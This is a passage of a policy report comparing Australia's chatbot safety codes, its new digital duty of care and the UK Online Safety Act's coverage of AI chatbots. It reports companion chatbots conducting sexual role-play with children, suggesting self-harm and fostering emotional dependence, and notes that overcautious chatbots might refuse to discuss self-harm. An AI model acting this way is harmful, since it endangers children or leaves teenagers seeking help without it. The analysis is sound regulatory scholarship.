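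The November case may matter more for chatbots because the provider had not done its risk assessments, which usually determine a chatbot's tier, and did not give eSafety its risk rating when asked. eSafety has not said what kind of service was involved. The code also covers companion chatbots inside messaging and gaming services, so the case could involve one, but nothing on the list indicates that it does.

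eSafety has a reasonable defence of this short list. It issued its first direction 71 days after the codes took effect, and only after trying persuasion, as the enforcement pyramid recommends. The grace period for providers making a reasonable effort ended on 9 September 2026, and Parliament voted to replace the codes 77 days later. A regulator could hardly have taken a chatbot company from a first warning to a court penalty in so little time.

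The codes also gave eSafety rules to enforce. eSafety said in October 2025 that chatbots had "limited obligations" before the codes. Under the codes, eSafety can act against a service for having no age check, without first having to find a child the service has harmed.

But the two directions went to services that were obviously in breach and had no respectable product to defend. A popular assistant whose provider has classed it as Tier 2, and whose filters usually work, would be a much harder case. eSafety has not yet shown publicly how it would handle one.

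A recent case suggests that some companion apps escaped attention. Apple removed Talkie, a companion app made by the Chinese company MiniMax, from its App Store worldwide on 25 November 2026. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that Apple acted after ABC News and the UK-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism approached it for comment. Parents in Australia and the United States had told the journalists about sexual and abusive conversations between Talkie's characters and their children. The app was rated 18+, but thousands of children had reportedly used it. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) also links the removal to sexual content. Some of the conversations may predate March 2026, so they don't prove that Talkie broke the codes. But journalists got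 the app removed from Apple's store, and it was still on Google Play the day before Apple acted.

### The older rules on unlawful material

The rules on child sexual abuse material have been in force for longer, since December 2024 for AI services and other websites, so they give a better idea of what enforcement can achieve.

eSafety used the standard for AI services in September 2025 against a UK-based company with three "nudify" services. The services advertised options such as "schoolgirl" and "sex mode", according to Medianet. eSafety later said that people had used them to make child sexual exploitation material in schools. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) classed each of them as "high impact" generative AI.

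The warning worked, at least for a while. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company* reports that the company restricted access from Australia, where its services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month, on 27 November 2025. That was 86 days after the warning, and eSafety did not have to go to court.

The three services have since returned under a new owner, with compulsory age checks. Australian traffic to the "nudify" site that eSafety pursued in May rose sharply over the six months before the direction, a period that began at about the time the other three withdrew. Some of their users may have moved to this site, although eSafety does not draw this connection.

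Age checks are also an odd remedy for this kind of product, because they stop a 14-year-old from making fake nude pictures of a classmate but still let adults make them of other adults. Inman Grant seemed to accept this when she said that the codes would "at the very least" keep children off such sites. Parliament has since gone further, and Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of apps designed mainly to create fake nudes.

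eSafety says the standard requires companion chatbot companies to report child sexual exploitation material, including material that nobody has identified before. In their answers, neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported such material to the police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. Character.AI reported known material that users submitted but not new material that it detected in their prompts. Nomi gave seven-day suspensions to users who repeatedly asked for child abuse material, a response eSafety considered inappropriate.

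These practices occurred when the standard had been in force for at least six months. None of the four cases eSafety lists under the standards involves a companion chatbot. eSafety may have dealt with the companies privately, and leaving something out of an answer does not prove a breach. But the list gives chatbot companies little reason to fear enforcement.

#### Roblox and the value of outside testing

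eSafety took a different approach to the gaming platform Roblox, which had already introduced safety measures of its own. The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026) reports that eSafety tested the platform and found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Other users could also see children's profiles.

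In August 2026, Roblox gave an undertaking that eSafety can enforce in court. The company had three months to make children's accounts private by default and to stop adults from contacting children they did not know unless a parent consented. It must also pay for an independent audit of its safety measures, including its age-estimation technology, which was the first external audit eSafety had required. "Roblox cannot mark their own homework," Inman Grant said. Roblox responded that it had met the commitments it made to eSafety over the previous 12 months.

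The company's account differed from the test results, so eSafety might have missed the problem if it had relied on written answers, as it did with the companion apps. Testing a chatbot would be no harder in principle. An investigator could sign up as a 14-year-old, see whether the age check works and try the kinds of conversation that the codes restrict.

#### Large platforms and sexual extortion

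The richest companies have not done everything they could either. In July 2026, eSafety published its third report on how large platforms deal with child sexual exploitation and abuse, including sexual extortion, in which criminals obtain intimate images and threaten to share them. eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion between July and December 2025, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). Men aged 18 to 24 were the most affected group, so this number does not measure harm to children.

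Offenders often reuse the same phrases, and software can look for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*, singles out the failure to use this kind of language analysis. AdNews gives the details by company:

- Google used it to detect sexual extortion on YouTube, but not on its Meet, Chat or Messages services.
- Apple did not use it on iMessage and relied on a feature that blurs nude images for children.
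- Meta used it by default on Instagram, Facebook and Threads, but only on public or reported messages in Messenger and Instagram Direct.
- Discord tried it and stopped, because the tool's signals were not accurate enough.

Only Microsoft used tools to detect live child sexual abuse in video calls.

Discord's answer shows that an available tool isn't necessarily a good one. Meta's gap is partly a result of encryption, which prevents a company from reading private messages. Google's gap is harder to excuse because the company already used the technology on YouTube. Inman Grant said that in several cases eSafety had given platforms evidence of how criminals were using their services and advice on how to stop them, but had not seen an adequate response.

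A company that did not use a tool had not necessarily breached a code or standard, because eSafety was asking about the Basic Online Safety Expectations. But the older codes and standards had been in force for at least 18 months when the report appeared, and they had not been enough to make these companies adopt the tools.

Some companies had made progress since eSafety's earlier reports. Google and Snap did more to detect known abuse material, Meta introduced new tools to detect grooming, and Discord began blocking links to known material. eSafety calls these improvements "incremental" and credits them to its repeated questioning.

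### Whether children are safer

Nobody has yet published a study of whether the codes reduced harm to children, and the amount of harm before the codes is also uncertain. AEI complained in October 2025 that Australia was acting on anecdotes and a few highly publicised cases. Its best example was the education minister's claim that chatbots were telling children to kill themselves, which he made at the launch of an anti-bullying review that did not mention chatbots.

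eSafety's survey of children in early 2026 answers part of this criticism. It found that 2% of children had used a companion app meant for adults. Among children who had used any chatbot, 3% said that one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. These are small shares, but 3% of roughly 2 million child users would be about 60,000 children.

Herbert and colleagues could repeat the survey to see whether use falls, but they would need to ask about recent use, because a child who tried an adult app in 2025 would still count as having tried one. Before the codes took effect, 4% of children, or about 78 of those surveyed, had used a companion in the previous four weeks. A second survey of the same size could probably detect a fall of half, but not of a quarter.

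Such a fall would be hard to attribute to the codes because Australia's minimum age for social media accounts took effect in December 2025, Apple changed its store in several places at once, and Character.AI was facing lawsuits in the United States. The duty of care will add another change before anyone has measured the effects of the last one.

More surveys would also not show whether a particular chatbot's safeguards work. In a November 2026 statement marking ten years as Commissioner, Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances cannot show this. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that she wants regulators to have the skills and powers to examine AI systems independently.

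## Why did Australia vote to replace its industry codes?

Australia's codes list the kinds of material that chatbot companies must keep away from children. A duty of care is wider because it also requires companies to act against foreseeable harm from their products' design. The government had already promised such a duty when the chatbot codes took effect in March 2026. Most of the reasoning behind the duty comes from a review that ended in October 2024, while industry associations were still drafting those codes.

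### What the Rickard review found

The reviewer was Delia Rickard, who had spent more than a decade as deputy chair of Australia's competition and consumer regulator. She received 169 detailed submissions and held 72 meetings, 30 of them with community groups and 18 with technology companies. The government published her report in February 2025.

Rickard (2024), in *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, writes that the phrase she heard most often was "whack a mole". eSafety could get a harmful post removed, but this did little to change the service that had spread it. She recommended that companies have a single duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. She compared this to workplace safety law, under which an employer has to guard a dangerous machine whether or not any regulation mentions it. She expected the same approach to cope with generative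 AI and products not yet invented.

Her complaints about the codes mostly concern what they cover. Australia's Online Safety Act defines this material using the National Classification Scheme, a 1995 system for films, magazines and computer games. A classifier watches a finished film, then applies a statute, a national code and a set of guidelines. That process is slow for a website with millions of posts, and it suits a chatbot even less because a reply does not exist until the user asks for it.

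Companies disliked the system too. Telstra told Rickard that a company should be able to follow a code without knowing how to classify content. DIGI, one of the associations drafting the codes, wanted simpler tests for material that is lawful but harmful. eSafety also wanted to drop the link to classification.

The codes also miss harm that involves no restricted material. Rickard says the duty should emphasise five groups of harm, and the group for young people includes "problematic internet use" alongside bullying and grooming. A companion chatbot could pass every filter in the codes and still contribute to that problem by pleading with a child not to log off.

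The Basic Online Safety Expectations, which eSafety used to question four companion companies in 2025, were broad enough to cover such behaviour. But eSafety could penalise a company only for failing to answer its questions, not for failing to meet the expectations. The rules that did carry penalties were narrower. Rickard considered making the expectations enforceable but decided against it, because the Minister would have had to keep updating them as new dangers appeared.

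She also wanted companies running the largest and riskiest services to assess their risks every year and, as the last step, measure whether their safeguards worked. None of the four companion companies could give eSafety usable error rates for its filters, so this would have been a real change for them.

### Who should "hold the pen"

Rickard's ninth recommendation was that the eSafety Commissioner should draft mandatory codes on how to meet parts of the duty, then consult companies, academics and community groups. This reverses the existing procedure, in which the associations write the codes and eSafety comments on them.

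Her case against industry drafting is only a few lines long. She expected the regulator to finish sooner, and she wanted to spare the associations the time and expense. She does not argue there that the industry's drafts were weak. Elsewhere she observes that platforms earn money by keeping people online and often introduce safety measures late and under public pressure, but she uses this to argue for a stronger law in general.

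The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. After eSafety refused two industry drafts in 2023, its own standards took about 18 months to come into force, compared with 20 for the chatbot codes. The comparison is rough, because the standards dealt with the contentious question of scanning private files, though eSafety had the industry's drafts to work from. Rickard herself notes that writing detailed codes slowed the UK's law. A stronger argument is that her proposal would let eSafety enforce the duty before any code existed.

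The codes she proposed would not create a safe harbour, which protects a company from legal liability if it follows an approved code, even if harm occurs. Suppose a code required chatbot companies to show a helpline whenever a message contained a word from a list, and a company noticed that many distressed children never used those words. A safe harbour would let the company leave the list unchanged, but under her proposal it might have to do more because the duty would still apply.

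Rickard worried that a code would fall out of date between reviews and discourage companies from trying anything better. If an improvement might breach the code, a company could ask the regulator to approve it.

This approach gives companies less certainty, because a company that follows the code fully could still breach the duty. The existing codes hardly raise this problem, since there is no wider enforceable duty to prevent harm. A chatbot company that complies with its code has done most of what the law requires of it about children and restricted material.

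Rickard still encouraged the associations and eSafety to finish the second round of codes, so that people would have some protection while Parliament worked on a replacement.

### The evidence that industry drafts are weaker

Reset.Tech Australia, an advocacy group, made the argument about quality that Rickard left out. Its comparison found that the industry draft had weaker privacy settings for 16- and 17-year-olds, and its polls found that only 21% of adults and 14% of teenagers trusted industry to draft codes.

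With trust that low, people would probably doubt even a good industry code. The comparison of texts is better evidence of quality, although the group was looking at drafts that eSafety could still send back. eSafety also found serious gaps in the industry's drafts in both rounds.

Rickard quotes Reset.Tech's submission at some length on how the duty should be designed, but not on who should draft codes. The group argued that if a law is tied to kinds of content, companies assess their systems only after harmful content has appeared on them. A general duty would apply while they were still designing the product. That seems right for companion chatbots, because the company chooses a character's personality and how much it remembers before any child uses it.

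An industry draft would protect a 15-year-old's privacy better than a 16-year-old's. When eSafety registered the last of the codes, the associations credited collaboration between government and industry, and they could add that Parliament, not the industry, tied the codes to film classification. Both points are fair, but neither explains the difference in privacy protection.

### From the review to the vote

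The Australian Government responded 14 months after it published the review. Its *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) fully supports the single duty of care. It gives the ninth recommendation only "support in principle", which can mean that the government likes the aim but sees a better way to achieve it. It says that rules "made by Government", which Parliament would scrutinise, might support the duty. Industry would no longer write the rules, but eSafety would not necessarily write them either.

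The government also rejected Rickard's proposal to automatically place services used by more than 10% of Australians in a top tier. It said the duty would apply to any service that posed a risk, so a fixed threshold was unnecessary. This makes sense for companion apps, which can be dangerous with few users, although Rickard would also have let eSafety add small, risky services to the top tier.

The government put off separating online safety law from film classification, although the industry and eSafety had both asked for it.

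In May, the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) explained how ministers were developing the duty. In June, the government planned to spend a year incorporating the codes and standards into it, according to Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*. Schedule 3 of the Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), dated 8 September, would repeal the codes and standards after 12 months. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm summary, adds that the new regime would also replace the Basic Online Safety Expectations.

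The public had two weeks to comment on the draft, about half the time the associations had allowed for the chatbot codes. A Senate committee then held an inquiry, which gave critics another chance to comment.

The House of Representatives first passed the bill on 28 October. The governing Labor Party lacks a Senate majority, so it made a deal with the Greens on 24 November. The Senate then passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, and the House gave final approval the next day by 97 to 43 (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026).

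Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) confirms that the new law supersedes the industry codes. On the draft's timetable, the codes would stay enforceable until about the end of 2027. A stand-alone chatbot's first compliance report cannot be due before March 2027, so eSafety would have time to demand one but probably not to do much more under the codes.

### What the duty asks of a chatbot company

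The law requires online services, including AI chatbots, games and apps, to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", as quoted by Information Age. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that services must better protect under-18s from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders, and that users must prove their age to see pornography. Much of what the chatbot codes covered will therefore remain in the law after the codes have gone.

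A single duty could also simplify the rules. The code that applies to a companion chatbot depends on where a child finds it, which would matter less if every service owed the same basic duty.

#### Emotional dependence

The main addition for chatbots came from Kate Chaney, a member of the House who belongs to neither major party. Her amendment, which the government accepted in October, adds a type of chatbot behaviour to the bill's list of harms. The behaviour counts only if the chatbot both simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), a blog post that takes the wording from the Guardian.

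The amendment requires services to protect children from this behaviour. It does not stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports. The evening before the House vote, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a wake-up call for Parliament.

The codes contain nothing like this. They would allow the owner of the imaginary companion app described earlier to remove the sexual scenes, add a filter and stop checking ages. The amendment would also require the owner to consider whether a 14-year-old was giving up her friends for a virtual one. Because it describes what a chatbot does rather than how a company markets it, the amendment could also apply to an assistant that talks to a child like a devoted friend.

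A breach may be difficult to prove. A child with few friends may turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, and her chat logs might not show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. eSafety could more easily look for features that encourage dependence, such as replies that express hurt when a child wants to leave.

#### Risk assessments

Smalley reports that companies must assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. The yearly deadline improves on the code for stand-alone chatbots, which sets no deadline for reassessing a service after a change. But a chatbot company may replace its model several times in a year, so the law will work better if regulators treat a new model as a major design change.

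#### Penalties and lawsuits

The government first proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, more than twice the A$49.5 million available under the codes. The Greens' amendments raised this to 5% of a company's global revenue. Information Age describes the result as A$109 million or up to 5%. The 5% figure is larger for companies with global revenue above A$2.18 billion (A$109 million ÷ 0.05).

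The new maximum fine makes it much less attractive for a giant company to pay and carry on. It changes little for Nomi, which had seven employees in 2025 and probably couldn't have paid the old maximum either. A company that small is deterred more by the likelihood that the regulator will notice it than by a larger fine.

Users will also be able to sue for damages without going through eSafety. Information Age reports that the Greens won this right in their deal with the government, but the idea is older than the deal. On 30 October, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) had already warned in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that a right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits.

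This may prove the most powerful part of the law for chatbots, given the pressure that American parents' lawsuits had already put on Character.AI. But an Australian family would probably still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, and might struggle to collect damages from a small foreign company.

#### Testing under a false identity

Rickard recommended that eSafety be allowed to investigate using "sock-puppet accounts", which conceal who is behind them. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's inquiry report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists sock puppet identities among the bill's main provisions. An investigator posing as a child could talk to a companion chatbot over several weeks and see whether it encourages dependence.

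The bill also has provisions on researchers' access to data. These could help researchers finally measure how often chatbots harm children, if the companies that hold the chat logs have to take part.

#### Who fills in the details

Someone still has to decide what "appropriate action" means for a chatbot. The government's April response envisaged ministers making the rules and Parliament scrutinising them. The bill gives the Communications Minister powers over the tools that let users control their feeds. Rickard had wanted eSafety to write the detailed rules.

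Ministers, unlike industry associations, answer to voters. But they know less about chatbots than eSafety does, and a large company that can no longer draft a code can still lobby the minister who makes the rules. The conflict of interest may be smaller than before, but it has become harder to see, because the associations published their drafts under their own names.

### The objections

The conservative Coalition, the main opposition, criticised the law as vague and dangerous to free speech. Its communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, said it rested on "undefined concepts of harm", and opposition leader Angus Taylor called it "authoritarian". In September, the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* accepted that Australians want their children protected online, but said the draft had too few safeguards for journalism and gave the Minister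 too much power. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vague definitions of harm, combined with fines of up to 5% of revenue, would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

Albanese replied that the law would give Australians more choice over what they see by letting them opt out of a platform's algorithmic feed. This reply addresses complaints about feeds better than it addresses complaints about deleted posts.

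The free speech objection applies more to social media than to chatbots, because an overcautious social network might delete a user's political opinion, while a companion chatbot's reply to a 13-year-old doesn't express any person's opinion. But an overcautious chatbot company might refuse to discuss self-harm or drugs at all, leaving teenagers who want help with one less place to ask. The bill excludes some material from its definitions of harm, and the Senate committee considered how the exclusions should treat public health and harm reduction material.

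Vagueness is a bigger concern for chatbots. The committee also examined whether the main standard, "appropriate action", was clear enough. Under the codes, a company could at least look up five kinds of material and three risk tiers. "Appropriate action" gives it much less guidance until someone writes the rules.

Johnson and Ambrose, who work for a US technology think tank, would prefer a law aimed narrowly at demonstrable harms. They also fear that eSafety's powers could weaken encryption, which protects private messages. A narrower law would be easier to follow, but if it required proof of harm first, it might do nothing about emotional dependence until many children had experienced it. UTS (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, argues instead that the draft was too narrow, because its concept of a safe online environment probably left out risks to elections and media freedom.

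Age checks also raise a privacy problem. In November 2025, a Senate committee had "deep reservations" about making people give sensitive personal data to search engines and social media companies, according to Biometric Update's *Age checks for social media not ready says Australian parliamentary committee*. In its other recommendations, the committee favoured making platforms more accountable over age checks.

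Parliament's new law does both, combining a duty of care with proof of age for pornography. The privacy risk is probably greater for companion chatbots than for search engines, because hackers could blackmail users if they matched verified identities to months of intimate conversation. Age checks that reveal only whether a user is over 18 would reduce this risk.

### Did the codes fail?

The dates make it unlikely that the government decided to replace the chatbot codes because they had failed.

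| Date | Duty of care | Chatbot codes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Rickard finishes her review | The associations begin public consultation |
| February 2025 | The government publishes the review | The associations submit most of their drafts |
| 9 March 2026 | | The codes take effect |
| 14 April 2026 | The government responds to the review | |
| 8 September 2026 | The government publishes a draft bill that repeals the codes | |
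| 9 September 2026 | | The grace period for companies making a reasonable effort ends |
| 25 November 2026 | Parliament passes the bill | |

Rickard could not assess the chatbot codes because they did not yet exist. The government responded to her review 36 days after the codes took effect, and published the bill to repeal them the day before the grace period ended. The older codes had been in force longer, but her main criticism was that the system covered too little, not that companies were ignoring it.

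The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) gives the official view that the codes and standards "delivered important protections" but were no longer sufficient. In March, Inman Grant had said that the new codes "create meaningful protections for children" and that a duty of care would strengthen them, according to Medianet. Officials have a reason to speak well of their own work, and nobody has measured whether children became safer. But the new age checks at Character.AI and Apple suggest that "important" is not a great exaggeration, and the codes don't address emotional dependence, which supports the view that they were no longer sufficient.

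Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which an industry loses co-regulation by performing badly, therefore only partly explains the vote. Parliament had limited the codes to certain kinds of material in 2021, so even flawless drafts by the associations would have left out dependence. The government could still have asked the industry to draft codes under the new duty, but it chose not to. That choice was a judgement on industry drafting, which the refusals of 2023 partly supported.

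The new duty may also be less durable than the codes. Taylor has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. If the codes expire at the end of 2027 and a new government then repeals the duty, chatbots could end up covered by neither, unless that government brings the codes back.

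## How does the UK Online Safety Act share responsibility, and which chatbots does it cover?

The UK adopted a duty of care three years before Australia. Its Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023 and requires companies to protect all users from illegal content, and children from some content that is lawful but harmful. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027. The duties are broad but apply only to certain categories of service, and some companion chatbots fit none of them.

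### From risk assessment to fine

Each company first assesses how likely users of its own service are to come across illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or terrorist propaganda, and how much harm this could do. If children are likely to use the service, the company also assesses content that is harmful to them, including pornography, bullying and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It must then put proportionate safeguards in place. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and the main duties on content harmful to children followed in July.

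Ofcom does not approve these assessments in advance, and could hardly do so when the government estimates that the Act covers at least 100,000 services, according to *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, a news article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that rates its risks too low may therefore escape notice until something goes wrong. The Act is stricter than the Australian codes on timing, though. A company must reassess its risks before it makes a significant change to its service, while Australia's social media code allows up to six months afterwards. Replacing a chatbot's model would seem to be a significant change.

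Ofcom writes codes of practice, which list safeguards that companies can adopt. It sends each draft to the government, which lays it before Parliament, and either House then has 40 days to reject it. Under section 49 of the Act, a company that adopts the measures a code recommends for a duty counts as having complied with that duty.

A company can also protect users in its own way. Suppose a code recommends one method of finding self-harm videos, and a video company believes its own software works better. The company may use its software, but it must record what it did and why this meets the duty. If Ofcom investigates, the company has to defend its choice, while a rival that followed the code does not. Most companies will probably follow the code because it is safer.

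If a company breaches a duty, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can impose the fine itself and can do so for the original breach, while eSafety can do neither under the Australian codes. In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court for business disruption measures, which cut off a service's payments, advertising or access to UK users.

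### The safe harbour

Section 49 creates the kind of safe harbour that Rickard wanted Australia to avoid. It gives companies certainty, which is most valuable to small ones without in-house lawyers. The objection is that companies need not do more than the code requires. A company could identify a danger in its risk assessment and still do nothing about it if the code did not mention it.

Self-assessment makes this worse because Ofcom's codes recommend many measures only for services that are large or that have found a medium or high risk of a particular harm. A company that rates its risk as low has fewer measures to adopt, but gets the same safe harbour for adopting them. The safe harbour does not cover the risk assessment, so Ofcom can still penalise a company for a careless one.

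For example, on 16 November 2026, the minister for online safety laid one new code and amendments to four others before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) explains that Ofcom now recommends that relevant services use technology to detect child abuse images that nobody has previously identified. Until the changes take effect, a company can follow the codes without using it.

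Several people who shaped the Act think Ofcom has been too cautious. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped inspire the duty of care, told a House of Lords inquiry that the codes concentrate on takedown systems and age verification, which the Act specifically mentions (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, complained that Ofcom does not think companies are obliged to scan for illegal content, although the Act requires them to prevent access to it. Jeremy Wright, the minister when the government published its original plans, said that "the Act allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take".

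These witnesses have some motive to blame the regulator for the disappointments of a law they helped to create, and Wright admitted that he was not impartial. But anyone can check Woods's point against the codes. If she is right, the safe harbour makes Ofcom's caution more damaging, because whatever Ofcom leaves out of a code becomes more or less optional.

Ofcom responds that its codes are a foundation it will strengthen over time. The Act also limits what the codes can contain. Each measure must be proportionate, technically feasible and clear enough for a company to know what to do. An instruction to fix whatever the risk assessment finds would probably not be clear enough. The November drafts support Ofcom's claim that it can strengthen the codes, but the process is slow. The drafts reached Parliament 23 months after Ofcom published its first codes in December 2024.

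The safe harbour is a particular concern for chatbots because Ofcom designed the codes mainly for other products. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, describes Ofcom's advice to chatbot providers on takedown and complaints as "almost certainly insufficient". A chatbot's reply has usually reached its only intended reader before anyone can complain, whereas a social network can remove a harmful post before most people see it.

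### Four chatbots and the scope test

Ofcom set out which chatbots it can regulate in Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer published on 18 December. The Act applies to a chatbot that is, or is part of, one of three kinds of service:

- a user-to-user service, where people can share content with other users
- a search service, which searches more than one website or database
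- a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio

A chatbot is outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. This is true regardless of how many children use it or how attached they become to it.

#### A companion app with no sharing and no web search

Replika is the usual example of a chatbot that the Act may not cover. Winston Taylor concludes that it is not a user-to-user service, because users never encounter what other users have written, and compares it to a single-player game. If the app also has no web search and cannot produce pornographic images, video or audio, its provider has no duties under the Act.

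A companion app becomes a user-to-user service if users can publish the characters they create, as on Girlfriend GPT, or bring several people into one conversation with the chatbot. Other users only need to be able to encounter the content, even if nobody ever does. Ofcom said in an open letter in late 2024 that when one user makes a character and offers it to others, Ofcom treats the character's replies as user-generated content. It wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users had made chatbot imitations of two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

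So a companion chatbot company could leave the Act's scope by removing its character library and sharing features, without changing the private conversations in which a child might come to depend on the chatbot.

#### An assistant that searches the live web

Ofcom regards a chatbot that gives users live internet results as a search service, and ChatGPT's search feature appears to qualify. The Act defines search results as whatever the search engine presents in response to a request, so they can include an answer the model writes as well as a list of links. If the assistant draws on a pro-anorexia forum to answer a child's question about dieting, the provider has a duty to deal with the risk.

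But Winston Taylor identifies two difficulties. An assistant may buy its search results from another company, in which case it isn't clear which of them provides the search engine. It also isn't clear where searching ends and chatting begins. A 14-year-old might ask an assistant to find a running club, which it does by searching the web, and an hour later tell it that she hates her body. If the assistant answers the second message from what the model learned in training, the Act may not cover that answer, even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

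#### A chatbot built into a social network

A social network is a user-to-user service, and Ofcom says the Act covers a chatbot that forms part of one. Winston Taylor is less sure how much this achieves, because the duties of a user-to-user service concern content from users, and replies from a chatbot that the network itself runs may not count as user content. The network might have to consider the chatbot in its risk assessment but have no duty to act on what the chatbot tells a child.

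However, if the child posts the reply for friends to see, it becomes user-generated content like any other. The Act also treats content as a user's own when the user produces it with an automated tool, including a chatbot hired from another company. Oddly, a network therefore has clearer duties over chatbots its users control than over the chatbot it built. Australia's codes avoid this problem by applying duties directly to companion features inside social networks.

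#### A generator of sexual images

A service with an AI tool that can generate pornographic images must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from them, even if it has no sharing or search features. A tick box does not meet this requirement. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), a law firm's guide, dates the duty for services that publish their own pornography to 17 January 2025.

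Criminal law goes further where the images show real people. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reports that creating an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or asking someone to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026. Parliament has since created offences for making or supplying tools designed to produce such images. Unlike the age checks that eSafety demanded of "nudify" services, these offences also protect adults.

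In July 2026 the government wrote that the Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most. That is probably true of the services, since the most popular assistants can search the web. But the search and social network cases show that covering a service does not necessarily mean covering most of its conversations.

### Sexual role-play in text

Ofcom's explainer mentions pornographic images, video and audio but not text, which reflects the Act itself. Section 79 defines pornography for services that publish their own material, and it excludes content that consists only of text, even if emojis accompany it. Section 61 makes the same exception for user-to-user and search services.

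A companion app can therefore engage in sexually explicit text role-play with a 13-year-old without publishing pornography as the Act defines it. If the app is also a user-to-user service, the company might still have to act under a catch-all category for content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. This depends on the company's own assessment, and an age check is not automatically required.

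The imaginary app from the discussion of Australia's codes would need an age check there for its written sexual scenes alone, while in the UK it might need one because its picture generator sometimes lets nudity through. The company could remove the picture generator, keep the written scenes and fall outside the Act.

There is a reasonable case for treating text differently in a law about publishing, since few people would want readers of novels to have to show identity documents. That case is weaker for role-play, where the child takes part. A 13-year-old girl told the helpline Childline that she had seen far more explicit things online, but that role-playing with an app's characters felt "more real".

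### A law about sharing

The gap goes back to 2019, when the government published its first plans for the Act and the main worry was that social networks showed children harmful posts by other people. The Act therefore applied its duties to users' content and search results, and left out most of what a company produces itself. A chatbot fits this division poorly because the user writes the prompt and the company's model writes the reply.

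The Act covers users who post through automated tools, and content from a bot can amount to an offence under it. But these provisions suit a bot that posts to other people better than one that acts as a friend to a single child. ChatGPT appeared less than 11 months before the Act became law, when the bill was well advanced.

Wright told the Lords committee that he had preferred a duty of care to a list of dos and don'ts because such a list goes out of date almost as soon as it is finished. The Act's description of companies' duties avoids this problem, but its list of which companies have those duties has a similar one. Australia's new law avoids this particular gap by naming AI chatbots among the services it covers.

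Simply adding chatbots to the list would leave another problem. Many crimes require intent, and under the Act, companies consider a person's state of mind when they judge whether content is illegal. Winston Taylor notes that the Act does not settle whether a chatbot can have the required state of mind, or whether its provider's or user's intent should count instead. If nobody had the intent, a threatening message might not be "illegal content", and the company would then have no duty to deal with it.

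### The 2026 legislation

On 16 February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that the government would extend the Act to the chatbots it did not cover. The government planned to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before the House of Lords, and said it wanted to be able to act "within months" when the evidence pointed to a need.

The government opened a public consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, on 2 March and sought further powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. Questions 26 to 30 covered chatbots, including their benefits for children and their riskier features, according to CMS's *The “world’s most ambitious” consultation on social media?* (2026). Both bills were law by the time the consultation closed on 26 May, so Parliament gave ministers the powers before they had decided how to use them. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*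 dates both acts to April, with the Crime and Policing Act receiving royal assent on the 29th.

#### Two powers

The Crime and Policing Act inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State amend that Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit serious crimes. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) explains that ministers could place illegal content duties on AI providers, make them report AI-generated child abuse material and extend Ofcom's powers. An AI service means any internet service that can generate AI content, whatever proportion of its content is AI-generated. This would cover private companion apps and a bank's help bot.

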